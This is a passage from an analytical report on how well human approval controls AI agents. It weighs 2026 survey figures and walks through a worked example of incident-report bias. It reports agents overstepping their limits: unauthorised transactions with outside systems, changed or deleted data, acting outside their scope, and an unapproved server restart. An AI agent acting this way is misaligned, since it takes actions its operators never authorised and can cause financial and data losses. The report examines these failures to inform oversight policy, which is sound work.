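| Too low a stakes tier | PocketOS | The software treats a change of bank details as an ordinary edit | Require approval, and delay the first payout to the new account |

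Replit and Railway both responded to a deletion without adding a human approver. Their fixes cost users less time than an approval prompt would.

### How common unwanted actions are

Two surveys from 2026 suggest that companies often see agents take unwanted actions. Salt Labs, part of the security company Salt Security, surveyed more than 380 security and technology professionals. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports that 49.8% of them had confirmed or suspected that an agent at their organisation took an action in the past 12 months that "wasn't intended, expected, or authorized".

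This definition is very broad. If the marketplace's agent answered a French buyer in French, that might be unexpected but would probably be welcome. But some of the reported actions sound more serious. Among respondents who reported an unwanted action, more than half described an unauthorised transaction or request to an outside system, and more than four in ten said an agent had changed or deleted data. These groups make up at least about a quarter and a fifth of the whole sample, respectively.

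The research firm Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence Security, a security company. Infosecurity Magazine reports that agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the organisations, that 29% had seen a measurable impact, and that 35.6% had caught a near miss before it did material harm. The last two figures add up to 64.6%, so each affected organisation probably falls into one of those two groups. If so, more than half of the affected organisations caught the problem in time.

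Both sponsors, like Illumio and Gravitee, have a commercial interest in alarming figures. Broad definitions can produce even higher figures. EY's survey, for example, included near misses as well as issues, and 99% of the organisations surveyed had one or the other.

The 49.8% and 65% figures don't separate approved actions from unapproved ones, so they can't show whether missing approval caused the trouble. An agent can exceed its scope even with a person's approval, as when participants in Yan's experiment let one buy an airport lounge pass. Many respondents also had trouble checking what had happened. Only 12.5% of Salt's respondents could consistently trace all of an agent's actions from the first instruction to the outcome. In EMA's survey, just over 46% couldn't easily produce a full record of one agent's actions over the past 30 days.

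The figures also depend on how much companies use their agents. Suppose agents independently do something unwanted once per 100,000 tool calls. A company making 200 calls a day would have about a 52% chance of at least one unwanted action in a year. The marketplace makes 2,000 calls a day, so it could expect about seven and would almost certainly answer yes. Two companies with equally reliable agents and the same approval rules could therefore give different answers.

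EMA's other results fit the Replit and Kiro incidents better. Only 34.2% of organisations check whether an agent is authorised at the moment it acts, while others rely on standing permissions, periodic reviews or inherited access. Christopher Steffen, who wrote the report, says the gap is between what companies write down and what they enforce. That is plausible, but to show that enforcement prevents incidents, EMA would have to compare incidents at the 34.2% with those at the rest, allowing for how heavily each group uses agents.

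### Refusals that nobody reports

Newspapers are unlikely to report that a supervisor refused a fraudulent transfer, even if she saved her company $20,000. No one will report that an agent restarted a server overnight without approval and nothing went wrong. Published cases therefore show how approval can fail, but not how often it does or whether unapproved actions are worth the risk.

Counting the incidents that do become public wouldn't solve this. In OpenAI's snapshot of its coding agent, about 93% of actions didn't need approval. If every action were equally risky and approval prevented nothing, unapproved actions would still cause about 93% of incidents, and a reader might conclude that approval works well.

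Under a graduated trust model, the opposite mistake is also possible, because the riskiest actions are the ones that go to a person. Suppose an agent proposes 100,000 actions:

| | Actions | Share that are bad | Bad actions | Caught by a reviewer | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval required | 7,000 | 1% | 70 | 49 | 21 |
| No approval required | 93,000 | 0.01% | About 9 | 0 | About 9 |

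In this invented example, approval prevented 49 incidents, but a person had approved the action in about 21 of the 30 that occurred. Someone who read only the incident reports might conclude that approval was useless.

The publicly known cases are also unusual in how they came to light. Lemkin was posting daily about his experience, Crane published his own long account, and the Financial Times saw Amazon's internal documents. None of these four cases involved a payment, but that is weak evidence of how often agents lose money, because a bank that lost money through its own agent would have good reasons to keep quiet.

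Near misses would be more informative if companies recorded how they caught each one. The 35.6% near-miss figure in EMA's survey could include problems stopped by an approver, a spending limit or an engineer who happened to be watching, and each would support a different approval policy.
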